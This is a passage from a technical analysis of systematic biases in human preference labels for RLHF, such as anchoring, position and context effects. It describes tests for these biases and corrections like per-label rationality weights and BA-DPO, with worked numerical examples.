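The F1 score measures agreement on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two figures in the right-hand column come from the group that saw a plain list. GPT-4's labels were the same throughout, so its score rose only because people's labels had moved towards them. People also took longer with the suggestions, 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 without, although an extra question about the suggestions may explain some of the difference.

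The experiment does not show how much of the change was anchoring. With 20 labels to consider, people may have overlooked some that applied, and a suggestion could have reminded them. A group that saw random suggestions would have helped separate the two explanations. Under either explanation, agreement among annotators who saw the same suggestions is weak evidence that their labels are right. Schroeder and colleagues also caution that experts may be less susceptible than crowdworkers.

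The simplest precaution is to collect people's judgments before showing them any suggestion. The rating scale can also provide anchors. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, to avoid anchoring, the original PRISM study had people rate answers on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and hid the underlying scores of 1 to 100.

### Turning an order effect into noise

Suppose the better of two answers has a true advantage of 1, and evaluators add 0.5 to whichever answer they see first. With β = 1, they pick the better answer 82% of the time when it comes first and 62% when it comes second. If the developer randomizes the order, they pick it 72% of the time on average, and the fitted advantage is 0.94.

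If the developer instead always shows one chatbot's answers first, that chatbot gets the whole 0.5 as part of its learned reward. With a random order, the better answer keeps its lead however strong the bias is, but a strong bias makes the labels much less informative:

| Bonus for the first answer | Better answer chosen, random order | Fitted gap | Labels needed, compared with no bias |
|---|---|---|---|
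| 0 | 73% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 72% | 0.94 | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 69% | 0.80 | 1.6 times |
| 2 | 61% | 0.45 | 5 times |
| 3 | 55% | 0.20 | 26 times |

The last column gives the approximate number of labels needed to rank the pair with the same confidence.

Position effects in people who judge chatbots seem to be near the top of this table. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, 530 people talked to four chatbots side by side in random positions and then ranked them. From first to last, the four positions won 24.1%, 23.2%, 24.1% and 28.6% of trials. The last position's advantage over the first is equivalent to a bonus of about 0.17. When GPT-4o role-played the same people and held its own conversations, the first position won 44.9% of trials and the last won 7.2%, equivalent to a bonus of about 1.8 for the first.

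Other language models favor one position less strongly when they judge pairs. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), which randomized the order of the answers, GPT-5.1 preferred the second answer 53% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 61%.

A position effect is hard to interpret when response order isn't randomized. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found that annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They suggest that the second response may have come from a stronger model more often, or that people may favour what they read last. Much of the difference came from slight preferences, which fits a small bonus for the second response that matters mainly in close calls.

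Asking evaluators whether position influenced them is unlikely to help. Wu describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. In Wu's own experiment, 50 people compared chatbot answers and then explained their choices. On some trials, the page secretly showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. Asking people to confirm or explain a label is therefore a poor check on it, though this result doesn't show that their original choices were arbitrary.

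A better check is to show the same pair in both orders. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) describes such a test with human annotators.

### Earlier items and earlier questions

The order of items within a session also affects ratings. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator noticed that after several highly subjective texts, the next one seemed more objective than it otherwise would have. This is a contrast effect, which pushes a rating away from what came before, whereas anchoring pulls it closer. It is only one person's impression, but the paper cites similar sequence effects in ratings of emotion, product reviews and hate speech. Annotators who all see the items in the same order share the error, but it averages out if each annotator gets a separate random order.

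The order of questions about a single item can also affect the labels. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) reports an experiment in which annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, and 39.3% when a question about offensive language came first. Randomizing the order would give a figure near 43%, but there is no reason to think this is the true rate. Randomization makes comparisons between items fair, which is enough for a reward fitted to comparisons. It does not establish the right absolute level, which matters for a rule such as "block anything that most annotators call hateful".

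### Which errors randomization can handle

Randomization works when a developer can change the cause of an error without changing the answer, as with screen position, item order, arbitrary anchors and the assignment of evaluators to answers. It can also work for tiredness if each answer is equally likely to appear early or late in a session.

A developer can randomize presentation order but not an answer's length, because shortening or padding an answer produces a different one. Changing confident wording or flattery also changes the answer. Shuffling the order of tasks doesn't remove a demonstrator's planning errors, because those errors depend on the task. A model's suggested label likewise depends on the answer. Randomizing the suggestions would remove the bias but make them useless, so hiding them is more sensible.

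Randomizing position can also fail if the effect of position depends on the answer. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the long one gets a bonus of 0.8 for coming first and the short one gets 0.2. This might happen because evaluators only skim what follows a long answer. In random order, the long answer still wins 57% of the time, and collecting more labels will not change this.

### When a third option changes the choice

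Context effects arise from the other options on offer. Researchers have concentrated on three, all of which involve adding an option to a choice between two:

- In the similarity effect, which Tversky analysed in 1972, a new option takes more of its share from the option it resembles.
- In the attraction effect, which Huber, Payne and Puto reported in 1982, a decoy that is clearly worse than one option makes that option more popular.
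- In the compromise effect, which Simonson described in 1989, an option becomes more popular when a new one makes it the middle choice.

Suppose answer A scores 8 for accuracy and 4 for warmth, answer B scores 5 and 7, and people choose each half the time. These invented figures show what each effect might look like:

| Third answer (accuracy, warmth) | A | B | Third | Reward of A minus reward of B |
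|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | – | 0 |
| Reworded copy of B (5, 7) | 50% | 25% | 25% | +0.69 |
| Decoy, worse than B (4, 6) | 40% | 58% | 2% | −0.37 |
| Extreme (2, 10) | 35% | 45% | 20% | −0.25 |

The last column is the reward gap between A and B that a Boltzmann model with β = 1 needs to reproduce the odds of A over B. A and B are the same answers in every row, so each should have a single reward and the gap should be constant. No pair of rewards fits more than one row, and changing β doesn't help because it rescales every gap by the same factor. A fit to all four rows would produce an average gap that depends on how often each third answer appeared in the data.

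The decoy is harder to explain than the copy. If half of the evaluators prefer A and the other half don't care which version of B they get, the choices in the second row follow without anyone making a mistake, so a model with several types of evaluator could fit them. But in the third row, B's share rises from 50% to 58% after the developer adds the decoy. If everyone picks their favourite and their preferences stay fixed, a new option can only lower B's share or leave it unchanged. No mixture of such evaluators can explain the increase, so preferences must depend on the set of options.

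### Near-copies in RLHF

These effects matter little when evaluators see an isolated pair of answers, because there is no third option. They matter more when evaluators choose from or rank four or more answers, or when they remember earlier answers.

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong et al., 2023) shows how near-copies among the options can reverse the ranking in a learned reward. ("IIA" is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.) Suppose 60% of people prefer one type of answer and 40% prefer another, and nobody cares which answer of their favourite type they get. If evaluators choose among two answers of the popular type and one of the other, each popular answer gets 30% of the choices and the other answer gets 40%. A Boltzmann fit then gives the less popular type a reward 0.29 higher. With one answer of each type, the shares are 60% and 40%, and the fit correctly puts the popular type ahead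 by 0.41.

They tested this by training reward models on answers to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 gave short answers and GPT-4 gave more detailed ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, instructed to look for an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. When each query contained one answer from each model, the reward model chose the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When each query contained one short answer and three detailed ones, its accuracy fell below 50%, although the simulated annotators still chose a detailed answer about 70% of the time. Those choices were split among three answers, so each detailed answer got about 23%, compared with 30% for the short one.

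Drawing the answers at random does not solve this problem, because a language model produces near-copies of whatever it tends to write. Suppose the starting model writes the type of answer most people prefer 80% of the time, and evaluators choose from four of its answers. By Xu and colleagues' formula, the learned reward favours the less popular type unless more than 66% of people prefer the popular one. The popular type is at a disadvantage because the model already writes it often.

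Xu and colleagues suggest that converting each choice into several pairwise comparisons might help. The obvious conversion counts the chosen answer as beating each of the others, but this fails in their own example. Each of the 30% of choices that favour the short answer produces three wins over detailed answers, while each of the other 70% produces only one win over the short answer. The short answer therefore wins an average of 0.9 comparisons per query and loses 0.7. Full rankings work better here because, if 70% of people rank all three detailed answers above the short one, a detailed answer wins 70% of the comparisons between the two types.

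Near-copies may also affect comparisons between whole chatbots. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, two of the four chatbots had been trained on PRISM preferences and gave answers of similar length. People picked these two as the best first response in 31.8% and 28.5% of trials, the untrained version in 22.0% and a version with a personalized prompt in 17.7%. The Boltzmann model predicts that the more popular trained chatbot would have won 44% of trials if the other trained one had been left out. It would have won 60% if everyone who chose the other had switched to it. Everyone saw all four chatbots, so the experiment can't show which prediction is closer.

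A third answer can also change the learned reward when evaluators see only pairs, as in the earlier Borda count example. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), RLHF on comparisons of two options almost always produced the majority's favourite. Adding comparisons with a third option made it almost always produce the other of the original two.

### Doubts about the attraction effect

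The attraction effect is the strongest challenge to a fixed reward for each option, but it is fragile. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) found no attraction effect in any of their 19 studies with realistic options, such as drinks that people could taste. Sometimes the decoy seemed to have the opposite effect. When they added a watery grape drink to a choice between normal grape and cherry, the share choosing normal grape fell from 53% to 39%, though this could be chance (p = 0.06).

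Their other experiments suggest that the effect depends on describing the options with numbers. In one, people chose between a safe gamble and a risky one, with or without a decoy slightly worse than the risky one. When the researchers gave the chances of winning as percentages, the decoy raised the risky gamble's share from 14% to 28%. When they showed the same chances as shaded areas on a wheel, the share rose only from 24% to 26%. Similarly, a decoy made people more likely to choose the slightly better television when they saw numerical ratings of picture quality, but not when they saw the pictures themselves.

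*More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) reports 91 attempts to produce the effect, only 11 of which gave reliable results. Verbal descriptions and pictures weakened it. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect requires people to notice that the decoy is worse and to have no strong preference beforehand. Trendl and colleagues later met these conditions in an experiment with films and still found no effect.

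There seems to be no published test of decoys on people who judge chatbot answers. Since these evaluators read text instead of comparing numbers, the attraction effect is probably weak in ordinary annotation. It could be stronger if the screen showed numerical scores for accuracy and helpfulness beside each answer, which is another reason to hide such scores. The similarity effect is a more likely problem, because language models often produce near-copies, which are enough to cause the effect when evaluators have different tastes.

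Replacing people with language models does not guarantee stable choices either. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives an example from a survey question about the importance of family. When the researchers removed the option "not at all important", a model's probability for "very important" fell from 84% to 75%, and that for "not very important" rose from 7% to 15%. The odds between those two answers fell from 12:1 to 5:1, although the model had given the removed option very little probability.

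## Testing preference data for structured error

A developer can look for structured errors before fitting a reward model. Each test compares the labels with what scalar noise alone would produce, and the simplest tests come first:

| Test | Scalar noise predicts | Structured error predicts | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat an item | Random changes, mostly on close pairs | The same error both times | Any stable bias |
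| Swap the order | Each position wins half the time | One position wins more often | Biases about the answers themselves |
| Reword the prompt | No more change than on exact repeats, and no average shift | Most people shift the same way | Biases that both wordings trigger |
| Change one feature | An even split, if the feature is irrelevant | One version wins | Whether the preference is legitimate |
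| Examine residuals | Prediction errors average zero in every subgroup | They lean one way in some subgroups | Biases the reward model has learned |
| Look for cycles | Cycles only by chance | Cycles that persist with more labels | Any bias that acts like extra reward |

### Repeated items and the noise ceiling

If a person compares the same two answers twice, independently picking answer A with probability p each time, the two choices agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The rate of agreement therefore limits how well any model can predict the person's choices.

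In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot answers to their own questions, then judged 75 of the pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. If we ignore ties and assume that people choose the answer they usually prefer with the same probability p for every pair, then p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68, which gives p = 0.8. Even a model that knew these people's preferences perfectly would predict only 80% of their choices, a limit called the noise ceiling.

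The ceiling on a model's accuracy could be lower. If people were certain about 36% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest, they would still agree with themselves 68% of the time, but the best possible model would be right only 68% of the time. The true ceiling lies somewhere between 68% and the higher estimate.

People repeated 74% of the choices they had first marked "much better" and 59% of those they had marked "slightly better". Scalar noise would produce this pattern, although the sample is small enough that the difference could be due to chance. The study's reward model predicted 72.8% of the "much better" choices. The highest accuracy any model could expect on those choices is between 74% and 85%, so the reward model is closer to the limit than it first appears.

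Repeating items does not reveal stable biases, because an annotator who always favours longer answers, or always takes "helpful" to mean "reassuring", will make the same choices again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 others in between and 15–20 repeats per annotator. At 70% agreement, 20 repeats give a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which is enough to find someone who answers at random but not to rank careful annotators.

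### Why agreement between raters is not enough

A shared bias can increase agreement between evaluators. Suppose two answers are equally good, but everyone adds 3 to the longer one's score. At β = 1, each person picks the longer answer 95% of the time, so any two people agree 91% of the time. Without the bias, they would agree half the time.

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had some people read chatbot answers and others hear a synthetic voice speak the same words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of one reader's ratings was 0.24. Averaging the ratings of about nine people raised the reliability to 0.74 for readers and 0.81 for listeners. The noise ceiling, which is the highest correlation any model could have with the ratings, is the square root of the reliability, as in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*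 (2026). That ceiling is about 0.49 for one reader's ratings and 0.86 for the average of about nine readers' ratings.

Yet readers and listeners favoured the same answer on only 53 of 100 prompts. If both groups had the same preferences, their reliabilities would imply agreement on about 78. That figure is somewhat too high, because part of the reliability reflects differences between prompts rather than between the two answers to a prompt. Still, each group was fairly reliable, so whether people read or heard the answers probably affected their judgments, an effect that more raters of only one kind would not have revealed.

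Agreement within a panel can also give a misleading ceiling for model accuracy. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had panels of five designers compare AI-generated designs, and they report that one designer matches the majority of the other four 74% of the time. But their formula includes the designer's own vote in the majority. In a 3–2 split, it counts each of the three designers on the majority side as matching the other four, even though those four are tied 2–2. Counting each tie as half a match gives about 60%. The study's small model scored 61%, so it was about as accurate as a single designer rather than 13 points worse.

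### Swapped order

*PARIKSHA* (2024) repeated 10% of its comparisons of multilingual chatbots in the opposite order. People gave the same verdict both times in over 90% of cases on average, and the study concluded that position bias was very low. But they may have been consistent partly because they remembered their first verdicts. *FiRE* (2026), which evaluates machine translation, avoided this test with people for that reason.

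The rate of changed verdicts is also an insensitive measure of position bias. Suppose the better answer has an advantage of 1, people add 0.5 to whichever answer comes first, and β = 1. They would change their verdict on 42% of pairs if the order were swapped and on 38% if the same order were repeated. A developer would need thousands of pairs to detect that difference, but only a few hundred labels to detect that the first answer wins 60% of the time instead of 50%. *LLMAdBench* (2026) reports these two measures separately for language models that act as judges.

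The second measure only requires the order of the two answers to be random across people, so nobody has to see a pair twice. A developer can also include pairs of identical answers, as *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did to check annotators' attention. If people consistently prefer one of two identical answers, only its position can explain the preference.

### Reworded prompts and unstable ratings

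Survey research offers two explanations for why a person might judge equivalent prompts differently. One is that the person has no opinion on the question, and answers given without one are called non-attitudes. Converse found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. The other is that the person forms a preference on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind. Slovic described these constructed preferences in 1995.

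Non-attitudes and constructed preferences affect a learned reward differently. In a comparison, a non-attitude is like a choice at β = 0, so it averages out to an even split. A constructed preference may not average out, for example if a particular word alarms most people.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in two public datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings of chatbot answers from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

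By this measure, 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The median person was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

The PRISM figure is weak evidence of whether people contradict themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had the same answer. PRISM participants saw up to four models' answers to each opening prompt, and a person who rates different answers differently is doing the task correctly. The figure also depends on which pairs are included. In a robustness check at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of 43,933 PRISM pairs were inconsistent.

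Ghafouri and colleagues then examined the 44 inconsistent PRISM pairs in which the prompt, answer and model all matched. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, four to mistakes such as not reading the answer, and one to a real but unsettled preference. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54. That answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

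These cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often, because all 44 already differed by at least 15 points. The researchers also relied on their own view of whether anyone could have a stable preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they classified every inconsistent greeting as a non-attitude. Some of the reversals may have happened on a single occasion, because after the opening turn PRISM participants rated two answers from the same model side by side, and those answers could be identical.

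The PluriHarms figure of 35.7% comes from only seven pairs of prompts, chosen with a similarity threshold of 0.7 instead of the 0.9 used for PRISM. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the pairs equivalent in meaning and expected different ratings for the other four. Those four pairs supplied 392 of the 673 observations, so the figure includes many differences that may be reasonable.

The equivalent pairs are a better test. On these, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. Even this could be ordinary noise, because nobody rated the same prompt twice. If each rating had a random error with a standard deviation of 15 points, about 16% of pairs would differ by more than 30. The average shift between the two wordings is more informative:

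| Equivalent pair | Average shift | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of bank executives | 0.0 | 5% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | +1.1 | 22% |
| Defeating a reactor's safety systems | −14.9 | 24% |

Many people changed their ratings of the app prompts, but the changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, as expected from scalar noise. Only the reactor prompts produced a large shared shift. The higher-rated wording mentioned ignoring alarms, which some people may reasonably have found more dangerous. In a separate survey of 15 people, one of two rewordings produced a statistically significant shift.

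### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that inconsistent PluriHarms raters judged the prompts 13 points less harmful on average than consistent ones. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. In their simulations, which drew five raters at a time, removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority judgment on 18.6% of prompts.

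The paper's appendix gives a smaller effect than the headline figure. Using only consistent raters flipped 17 of the 150 judgments, or 11.3%, and using only inconsistent raters flipped 11. These add up to 28 flips, or 18.7%, which may be where the headline figure comes from. The paper also lacks a comparison with removing a random half of the raters, which would flip some judgments by chance.

More importantly, this part of the study measured inconsistency by dividing the variance of a person's ratings within a harm theme, such as child harm, by the variance in random sets of the same person's ratings. It did not use repeated or reworded items. A careful rater who distinguishes mild prompts from severe ones within a theme can therefore look inconsistent.

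The limits of the scale can then link inconsistency to leniency without any random error. Suppose two people rank ten prompts identically, but one feels that every prompt is 40 points more harmful than the other does. Ratings cannot go below 0 or above 100:

| Rater | Five prompts in a severe theme | Five other prompts | Average | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70, 90, 100, 100, 100 | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 71 | 0.25 |
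| Lenient | 30, 50, 70, 90, 100 | 0, 0, 10, 20, 30 | 40 | 0.63 |

The strict rater looks more consistent because three of the severe prompts reach the top of the scale. In a theme of mild prompts, the bottom of the scale would have the opposite effect. This explanation therefore works only if most themes contain prompts that people find fairly harmful, which is plausible for a list of harm themes. People also differ greatly in how they use a scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), the share of scores at the two ends of a five-point scale ranged from 10% to 81% across annotators.

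Random answers could contribute too, because they pull a person's average towards the middle of the scale. If attentive people rate a prompt 80, someone who clicks at random 30% of the time will average 71 and look lenient. Lowering the average by 13 points would take random clicks 43% of the time, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A developer could check for carelessness using a harmless prompt that attentive people rate 6. The person who clicks at random 30% of the time would average 19 and look strict, while a lenient rater would not.

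The correlation therefore doesn't show that unstable judgments are biased towards leniency. Some lenient raters may have different values, in which case removing them would remove a point of view. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether filtering improves a reward model.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

Repeats and rewordings can't detect a stable preference for length, but the padded pairs described earlier can. If padding doesn't matter to people, they should choose the padded and unpadded answers equally often. Detecting a 55–45 split takes about 400 independent labels. As with the rewritten answers discussed earlier, padding can change more than the intended feature.

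An even split can also hide strong preferences in opposite directions. Each pair of answers in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* came from the same question and the same language model, but only one answer drew on stored information about the user. Under ordinary instructions, people preferred that answer 39% of the time and the other answer 42% of the time; the rest were ties. Indifferent people would repeat their choices only about half the time, but participants repeated 68% of theirs. They probably did care about the difference, but their preferences varied by question or by person.

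### What the fitted model leaves unexplained

A residual is the difference between an actual choice and the fitted model's prediction. In the earlier example, the first answer gets a bonus of 0.5. If the model ignores position, the residuals for the better answer average +10 points when it comes first and −10 points when it comes second. With scalar noise alone, both averages would be near zero.

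This works for position, time and annotator because a reward model normally doesn't have them as inputs. For length it works badly, because a flexible reward model learns the length bias as part of the reward, so the bias doesn't appear in the residuals.

Broukhim and colleagues instead modeled people's ratings directly from answer length, order and trial number. The second answer scored 2.6 points higher than the first on the 100-point scale. Longer answers also got higher ratings, which may partly reflect better content. But length had a stronger effect on readers than on listeners (p = 0.045). Content can't explain that difference, because both groups received the same words.

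Ratings did not drift over the 20 trials, although people worked faster towards the end. A session that short can't rule out fatigue over a full day of annotation. Testing for shared strain among raters would require session times and rater identities, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that datasets often lack the identities.

Residuals for individual annotators show who differs from the others, but not who is right. In one of Zhu and colleagues' panels, the pair that disagreed most on each of the five criteria always included the same designer. The researchers suggest giving such a designer less weight or collecting a second round of judgments, rather than excluding the designer. A developer who checks many features can also expect false alarms, since about one in 20 features with no real effect will look significant at the 5% level.

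### Checks for intransitivity

Under the Bradley–Terry model, reward gaps add up. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each gap is 1 at β = 1, so A should beat C 88% of the time. If A beats C only 73% of the time, the gaps don't add up, although the preferences still rank A above B and B above C. If C beats A more often than not, the preferences form a cycle and no reward can reproduce them. When three answers are equally good and each pair is labeled only once, the labels form a cycle a quarter of the time by chance, so this test needs several labels for each pair.

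Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, fit one score per item, then add up the squared differences between each pair's average result and the gap between the pair's fitted scores. They prove that their test can detect a problem only if people have compared three items in a loop and the average results around the loop do not sum to zero. Without loops, the scores fit every pair perfectly. Many preference datasets have only one pair of answers per prompt, so they contain no loops.

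A length bias passes this test even when the comparisons form loops, because the gaps between scores still add up after adding 0.6 to the long answer's score. Passing is also weak evidence that preferences are transitive. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) points out that the usual tests take transitivity as the null hypothesis, so a dataset can pass because it has too few labels to reveal a violation.

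Votes on Chatbot Arena violate the model. In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026), GPT-4 beat every other selected chatbot, but the win rates were not consistent with a complete ranking. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that giving each chatbot one score fails when chatbots are similar, and that models allowing cycles predict new votes hardly any better. The main problem in these votes therefore seems to be similarity between chatbots rather than cycles.

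Pooled preference data can contain cycles even when no one makes an error. If a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Before treating a cycle as a bias, a developer should check whether it appears in one person's choices.

A lack of cycles does not rule out such groups either. Five designers who ranked four images at random would produce a majority cycle on 21% of prompts. Zhu and colleagues found cycles on 6% to 15%, depending on the criterion, and concluded that the designers shared a weak common taste and were not divided into factions. But if three designers always agreed on a ranking and the other two always reversed it, the majority would match the three and never form a cycle. Checking whether the same designers agree with each other from prompt to prompt would distinguish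 the two explanations.

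## Correcting the evaluator model or the data

A developer who finds a structured error can prevent it in new labels or correct for it in the labels already collected. Each approach requires knowledge that ordinary comparisons do not provide:

| Correction | Procedure | What the developer must know | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the collection | Reword the question or train evaluators | What causes the error | People follow the rule in training but not on new tasks |
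| Downweight suspect labels | Give each label its own β | Which labels are suspect | No gain on errors that the detector misses |
| Add a bias term | Fit reward + b × cue, then drop b × cue | The cue, and how much of its effect is bias | The trained model avoids the cue or exploits another |
| Learn the bias | Fit the effect of the cue as a curve and subtract it | The cue, but not the shape of its effect | Scores still depend on the cue among answers to the same prompt |
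| Use a trusted set | Correct many biased labels with a few sound ones | Which labels are sound | The bias survives, and tests on similar labels miss it |

For demonstrations, learning the bias means fitting the planner, as Shah and colleagues did.

### Changing the question or the evaluator

Besides training people to follow an assumed model of choice, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried displaying each clip's partial return or segment regret on the screen in their delivery game. Each group had about 40 people, and their choices moved clearly towards whichever number they saw. Calculating these numbers requires the true reward, so a developer could not use this method in practice.

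The second change was only to the question. The researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage partial return, or with "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage segment regret. With nine people per group, the partial return question had a small but significant effect, and the segment regret question had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random outcomes, a question meant to make people consider where each clip ended moved them significantly towards segment regret instead. A developer should therefore test a new question before relying on it.

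Closer agreement between people's choices and the assumed model did not always produce a better reward. People trained in partial return followed it closely, yet rewards fitted to their choices did worse than rewards fitted to untrained people's choices. The researchers attribute this to partial return itself, which can leave the reward undetermined. Training in segment regret improved the fitted rewards in a new game, even though the training had not carried over to people's choices in that game.

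A developer could similarly tell people who judge text to ignore padding. In the game, the researchers could check whether an intervention improved the learned reward because they had told everyone what to value. A developer working with real preferences could not check this way, and evaluators who try to ignore padding might start to penalise useful detail.

### Giving each label its own β

Lowering β for every label cannot correct a bias that most evaluators share. Suppose three out of four labels favour a biased answer over a sound one. The best fit sets β times the reward gap to ln 3, or 1.10. The biased answer's learned reward is then higher by 1.10 at β = 1 and by 11 at β = 0.1, so lowering β widens the gap without correcting the order.

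Lowering β only for the labels that favour the biased answer can reverse the order of the two answers. When their rewards are equal, each label's influence on the fit is proportional to its β. Labels favouring the biased answer outnumber those favouring the sound answer three to one, so the sound answer gets the higher reward if the β of its labels is more than three times theirs.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β for each label with the formula

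β = σ(k(t − D)).

D is a language-model judge's estimate of the probability that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. β is one half when D equals the threshold t, and k sets how sharply β falls as D rises. Suppose t = 0.5 and the judge assigns D = 0.8 to the biased answer and D = 0.2 to the sound one. At k = 10, their labels get β values of 0.05 and 0.95, respectively, and the sound answer leads by 2.6. At k = 2, the values are 0.35 and 0.65, which are too close to reverse the order.

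The formula works because β depends on which answer the person chose. If β depended only on the prompt, both kinds of label would get the same β and the majority would still win. But depending on the answer makes β a rule for how much to trust each label, and the formula no longer describes how anyone chooses. In the example with k = 10, the fitted probabilities of choosing the two answers add up to 1.39 instead of 1.

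Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions that tend to trigger cognitive biases. In the best-known example, people read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate. Most judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The larger of two datasets, CogBias, had about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. For each question, the researchers paired a sound answer with a biased one and simulated the labels, three-quarters of which favoured the biased answer. They fitted a reward model to these labels and trained a small Mistral language model against it.

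The trained model gave the sound answer to 67.6% of test questions. With a fixed β of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, or a random β for each question, the figure was about 1.7%. The untuned model scored 42.4%. Changing the proportion of biased labels gave these results:

| Biased labels per sound label | Sound answers, β = 1 | Sound answers, β set per label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
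| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With β = 1, the model performed close to chance when sound and biased labels were evenly split, and it chose the biased answer almost every time in both cases where biased labels were the majority. The decline in the last column also fits the derivation, because the sound labels need more than three times the β of the biased ones in the second row and more than five times in the third.

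The gains depended heavily on the judge, a small Mistral model that identified the more biased answer in 82.2% of pairs. Compared with a fixed β, the per-label β raised the share of sound answers by over 80 points for the 21 biases on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most 1 point for the four on which it was less than 55% accurate. Horter and colleagues also added noise to the judge's scores and found that its correct adjustments to β remained larger on average than its wrong ones, even at 57% accuracy. They did not retrain the language model for this test, so the results for individual biases are better evidence of a weak judge's effect.

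The method also needs some trusted data. The researchers chose k and t using validation pairs for which they knew the sound answer. They also used 20 annotated examples of each bias to find and reverse judgments that were consistently wrong. In ordinary preference data, a pair may not have one sound answer and one biased answer.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences may be paternalistic. They reply that they do this only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good defence in Linda's case, where probability theory determines the right answer, but a much weaker one for someone who prefers a longer explanation.

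### Subtracting a declared bias

A developer who can name and measure the cue can add it to the evaluator model. BA-DPO, the method of Ferrara and colleagues, does this within direct preference optimization. It assumes that annotator i chooses A over B with probability

σ(R(A) − R(B) + bᵢ × [c(A) − c(B)]),

where c is 1 for an answer with the declared attribute and 0 otherwise, and bᵢ is the annotator's bias. After training, the developer keeps the language model, which represents R, and drops the bias terms. The method also needs pairs whose answers have the same value of c, since those reveal preferences that don't involve the attribute. In MultiPref, labelling the longer answer in every pair "long" would leave almost no such pairs. Requiring it to have 1.5 times as many words leaves 41% of the judgments.

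The labels don't determine how much of a shared preference is bias, because predictions stay the same if R rises by 0.5 for every answer with the attribute and every bᵢ falls by 0.5. BA-DPO starts with all the biases at zero and an unchanged language model. In the experiments, the bias terms absorbed most of the shared preference before the language model could. This split resulted from how training proceeded, since the loss itself doesn't favour it. By default, then, the method keeps the attribute about as common as it was in the starting model. A developer can choose a different target, such as equal rates for two groups of names, but length has no obvious target.

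To test BA-DPO on a known bias, Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to answers and simulated 60 annotators who tended to favour names associated with a particular gender or race. Ordinary direct preference optimization raised the share of favoured names from about 50% to 96–99%. BA-DPO removed 81–95% of that increase. On MultiPref's real labels, it removed about half of the added length. One bias term shared by all annotators worked about as well as separate ones, so a developer doesn't need annotators' identities for this correction.

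Ferrara and colleagues also checked whether the model's implied reward predicted labels better when answers differed in length. In the smaller language model, the difference was 13 percentage points with ordinary training and between 0 and 2 with BA-DPO. R-DPO, an earlier method with a built-in length correction, removed 77% of the added length, but its difference was −4 points, which the researchers interpret as a reversed bias.

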